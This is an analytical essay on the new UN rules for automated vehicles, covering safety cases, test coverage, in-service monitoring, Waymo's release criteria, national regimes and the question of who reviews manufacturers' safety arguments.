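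A coverage figure depends heavily on the chosen measure. Suppose ten conditions, such as light, rain and barrier type, matter when a car meets a closed lane, and each has five possible values. There are then 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. About 50 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values, which is 100% pairwise coverage, a common measure. But any three conditions have 125 combinations of values, so 50 tests can include at most 40% of them. If the car fails only at night, in rain and behind a patrol car, a test programme with full pairwise coverage can easily miss the failure.

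Simulation has to meet separate credibility requirements. The January draft called for information on the qualifications of the people who run the simulator, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers excessive. A proposed amendment of June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. This seems more useful than information on staff qualifications, because a simulator may reproduce braking distances to within 2% and still provide no evidence on whether cameras recognise cones in low sun.

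### Duties after approval

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles in service, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data for later investigation. According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, manufacturers must also report accidents, critical situations and safety-relevant software problems, along with regular totals for mileage, operating time and incidents. The mileage requirement is an important addition because American federal rules don't have one.

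Crashes are rare, so regulators also want early warnings. A European Commission paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' index of UN documents (2026) reports tests of simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead, the better of the two indicators reported, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time. An indicator of that quality might flag 80% of crashes along with 20% of normal driving. That may be enough to show that a fleet is getting worse after an update, but far too imprecise to pick out individual dangerous moments.

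### Claims, arguments and evidence

British industries such as offshore oil used safety cases long before carmakers did. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car recognises closed lanes". Evidence is something observed or calculated, such as a test result. The argument is the reasoning by which the evidence supports the claim. The January draft required this structure, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

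Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that a test report leaves unstated. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of the traffic cones in 50,000 images. This supports the claim about closed lanes only if the images resemble what the car will meet and closures are marked by cones. An assessor can then challenge either assumption without disputing the test.

A top-level claim such as "the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk" is too broad for any single piece of evidence to support. Engineers therefore divide it repeatedly into narrower claims until each is narrow enough to test. They also have to argue that the narrower claims together establish the broad one, which is easy to neglect because no test report covers that step.

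### A small safety case for closed lanes

Take an imaginary robotaxi company that claims its cars enter a closed freeway lane at most once in every 10,000 closures they meet. Its case might rest on five narrower claims:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | How the evidence could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The car has notice of planned closures | Comparison of road authorities' lists with site visits | Crews move cones after the visit, and police closures are never on a list |
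| The car recognises closures it has no notice of | Tests on recorded and simulated closures | The tests contain cones but no patrol cars weaving across the lanes |
| The car stays out of a closure it has recognised | Simulations in which staying out conflicts with another aim | A later update gives the other aim more weight |
| When unsure, the car slows and a remote assistant answers correctly | Track tests and timed drills | Assistants in a drill are expecting a closure, unlike those on an ordinary shift |
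| The company notices any entries and restricts driving | A check of vehicle logs against police reports | A car that did not recognise a closure logs a normal trip, and no police were there |

The argument can fail even if all the evidence is correct. Suppose site visits show that the lists omit 5% of closures, and tests show that the cameras miss 0.2% of all closures. The company multiplies the two and gets 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which just meets its claim. But the closures missing from the lists are the improvised ones, which are also the hardest to recognise. If every closure that the cameras miss is also missing from the lists, the car enters 0.2% of closures, or one in 500, which is 20 times the claimed rate.

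A good assessor would therefore ask how often the cameras miss closures that are not on a list. In this example they miss 4% of them. The company could keep its cars off freeways until that rate falls, or give them another source of information, such as direct messages from highway patrols. Running more tests on ordinary roadworks would not make the claim more credible.

The last row of the table matters for the whole regulation because in-service reporting depends on the company knowing what its cars have done. A car's log is least reliable for mistakes the car did not detect, so the monitoring also needs records from police, road crews and passengers.

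### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, which an American standards organisation first published in 2020, is a standard for writing and assessing safety cases for autonomous products. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects that a case has to address, along with examples of hazards and common mistakes, so that a developer can't leave out an awkward subject unnoticed. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe specific tests. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the assumptions in the case still hold. For the imaginary company, one indicator would be the share of closures that its cars encounter without advance notice. If that rose from 5% to 10%, the company would need to revise its argument even if no car had yet entered a closed lane.

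ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, guides developers through the engineering work that produces the evidence, from design to verification and validation. It applies to systems that do all the driving under limited conditions, and connects the separate car standards on malfunctions (ISO 26262), performance insufficiencies (ISO 21448) and cybersecurity. A developer could use it to decide which tests to run on the closed-lane function, then use UL 4600 to check the resulting argument for gaps. As a technical specification, it ranks below a full international standard and is easier to revise.

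### Waymo's criteria for releasing software

Waymo has described its approach in two papers. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) sets out the structure of its safety case, in which the top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. The company looks for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, in its driving behaviour and in the operation of the service. Waymo expects to revise the case as the system changes.

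*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) describes how Waymo decides whether to release a new version of its software. Its 12 criteria include predicted collision risk, performance in collision-avoidance tests, compliance with traffic rules and experience in the field. Using several criteria makes it harder for a low crash rate to hide another problem. But the paper does not give the thresholds a release must meet, so outsiders can judge whether Waymo considers the right subjects, but not how strict it is.

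About three months later, in August 2025, Waymo released an update after which its cars began passing stopped school buses. The update presumably passed this kind of review. If so, the criterion for traffic rules did not catch a conflict between two aims that arose only in particular situations with buses. A regulator who approved the list of criteria could not have known this either.

### How national systems differ

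In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, NHTSA acts mainly after deployment, through investigations and recalls. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, proposed requiring manufacturers to prepare safety cases, but NHTSA's recent work is on voluntary guidance. In July it began collecting comments on possible chapters for this guidance, including safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The comment period runs until July 2027.

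California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, and a state commission licenses passenger services. Permits let the state act quickly. For example, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways eight days before the company filed its federal recall. The April 2026 rules also require an explanation of how cars reach a minimal risk condition, which resembles one part of a safety case.

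Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally not liable for driving offences caused by the system. The act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government has planned to bring the full regulatory system into force in the second half of 2027.

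China is preparing mandatory national rules. In January 2026 its representative told the UN working party that these rules build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The added detail would make compliance easier to check, but it could also bring back some of the differences between countries that the UN rules are meant to remove.

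### The dispute over a standard without a number

Supporters argue that regulators should specify outcomes because driving software changes too often, and encounters too many situations, for a fixed test. University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) quotes Siddartha Khastgir, who leads its research on safe autonomy and welcomes rules that apply to any technology and any use. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers rules about what a system must achieve. Learned controllers are another reason not to rely on a fixed test, because a company could train its network on 20 published scenarios and learn little about how it performs in others.

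Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both object that nobody can measure "competent and careful". Consumer Reports wants objective criteria and independent checks. The Alliance also wants measurable criteria, but until they exist it would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. It would apply that standard to collisions too, because it considers the ban on causing them unachievable when sensors can be blocked and other road users behave unpredictably.

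The Alliance's objection to requiring perfection is reasonable, since no machine that relies on cameras can guarantee that it will never cause a crash. But if a judgement about overall risk replaced every strict rule, a system could repeat the same violation and still be judged acceptable because its average risk was low.

The European Union already had a law for fully automated vehicles, which also requires freedom from unreasonable safety risks. It gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At an average of 20 mph, the American death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the limit is roughly twice as strict. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet meets it would take 30 million hours without a death, more than twice the driving time in Waymo's record. Regulators therefore could not use the limit as a test before the first car goes on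 sale, though a company can use it as a design target.

Numbers are more practical for narrower claims. A fleet meets thousands of school buses a week, so a company could state in advance how many it may pass illegally before it has to stop driving near them. The UN rules leave such thresholds to the safety case. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises a proposal by the engineering society SAE for the accompanying guidance, under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. That procedure is sensible, but it doesn't set a threshold for frequency.

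### Who checks the argument

The manufacturer writes its own safety case and has a strong interest in concluding that the vehicle is safe. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". There is a precedent in aviation, where a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that contractors had left about 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

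Regulation 185 partly addresses this objection because the approval authority audits the safety management system, assesses the safety case and can order tests of its own. The objection is stronger in the United States, where no authority approves vehicles before sale. GTR 26 also provides for an independent review, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the January draft did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. AAMVA wants outside reviewers and public summaries of each safety case. Public summaries would be an improvement because they would let other engineers look for hazards missing from the safety case without seeing trade secrets.

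Even an outside assessor may lack the skill to judge a safety case. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth described in the text. The Alliance opposes review before deployment, so it has an interest in this claim, but few authorities have ever examined a learned driving system. Mutual recognition makes the problem worse. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, Britain replied that they applied only to authorities that grant one. A car's safety in every participating country may therefore depend on the skill of a single authority, and the manufacturer has some choice over which authority that is.

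Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. To help assessors apply it consistently, the working party submitted a guidance document in November and has set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can compare interpretations. It also plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

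These steps are reasonable, but the regulation's text makes them necessary. A British paper from September 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology. It seems right to read an approval the same way, at least for the first few years.

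### What the rules ask of a neural network

The rules require a manufacturer to show that the whole system drives safely, but the manufacturer can choose how to argue this. They are neutral about technology, so they neither forbid an end-to-end network nor require a conventional trajectory checker beside it. They also don't require a mathematical proof about a network or an explanation of its individual decisions. Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI, to produce evidence about the learned parts.

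This neutrality keeps the rules from becoming obsolete with the next change in network design, but it also gives assessors little guidance on the component that is hardest to assess. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems separately, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the root cause of an accident. The group would first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements, and then amend the text. A recorder in the car can preserve what the sensors detected and what the car did, but investigators may still be unable to determine why the network produced that action or whether a repair will prevent a recurrence.

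Remote assistance is another gap. A British paper suggests considering new requirements for how a car should behave when it expects remote help and gets none. These requirements would also have to cover wrong answers from remote assistants, like the one the Waymo car in Austin received.

The Netherlands has proposed an audited "AI management system" covering training data, model development, testing and changes. One stated aim is to avoid re-approving each update to a model. This would let companies fix dangerous behaviour quickly, but updates can also introduce it, as one did in Waymo's school-bus problem. The audit would have to establish how a company decides which parts of the safety case an update has invalidated, and what it retests before releasing the update.
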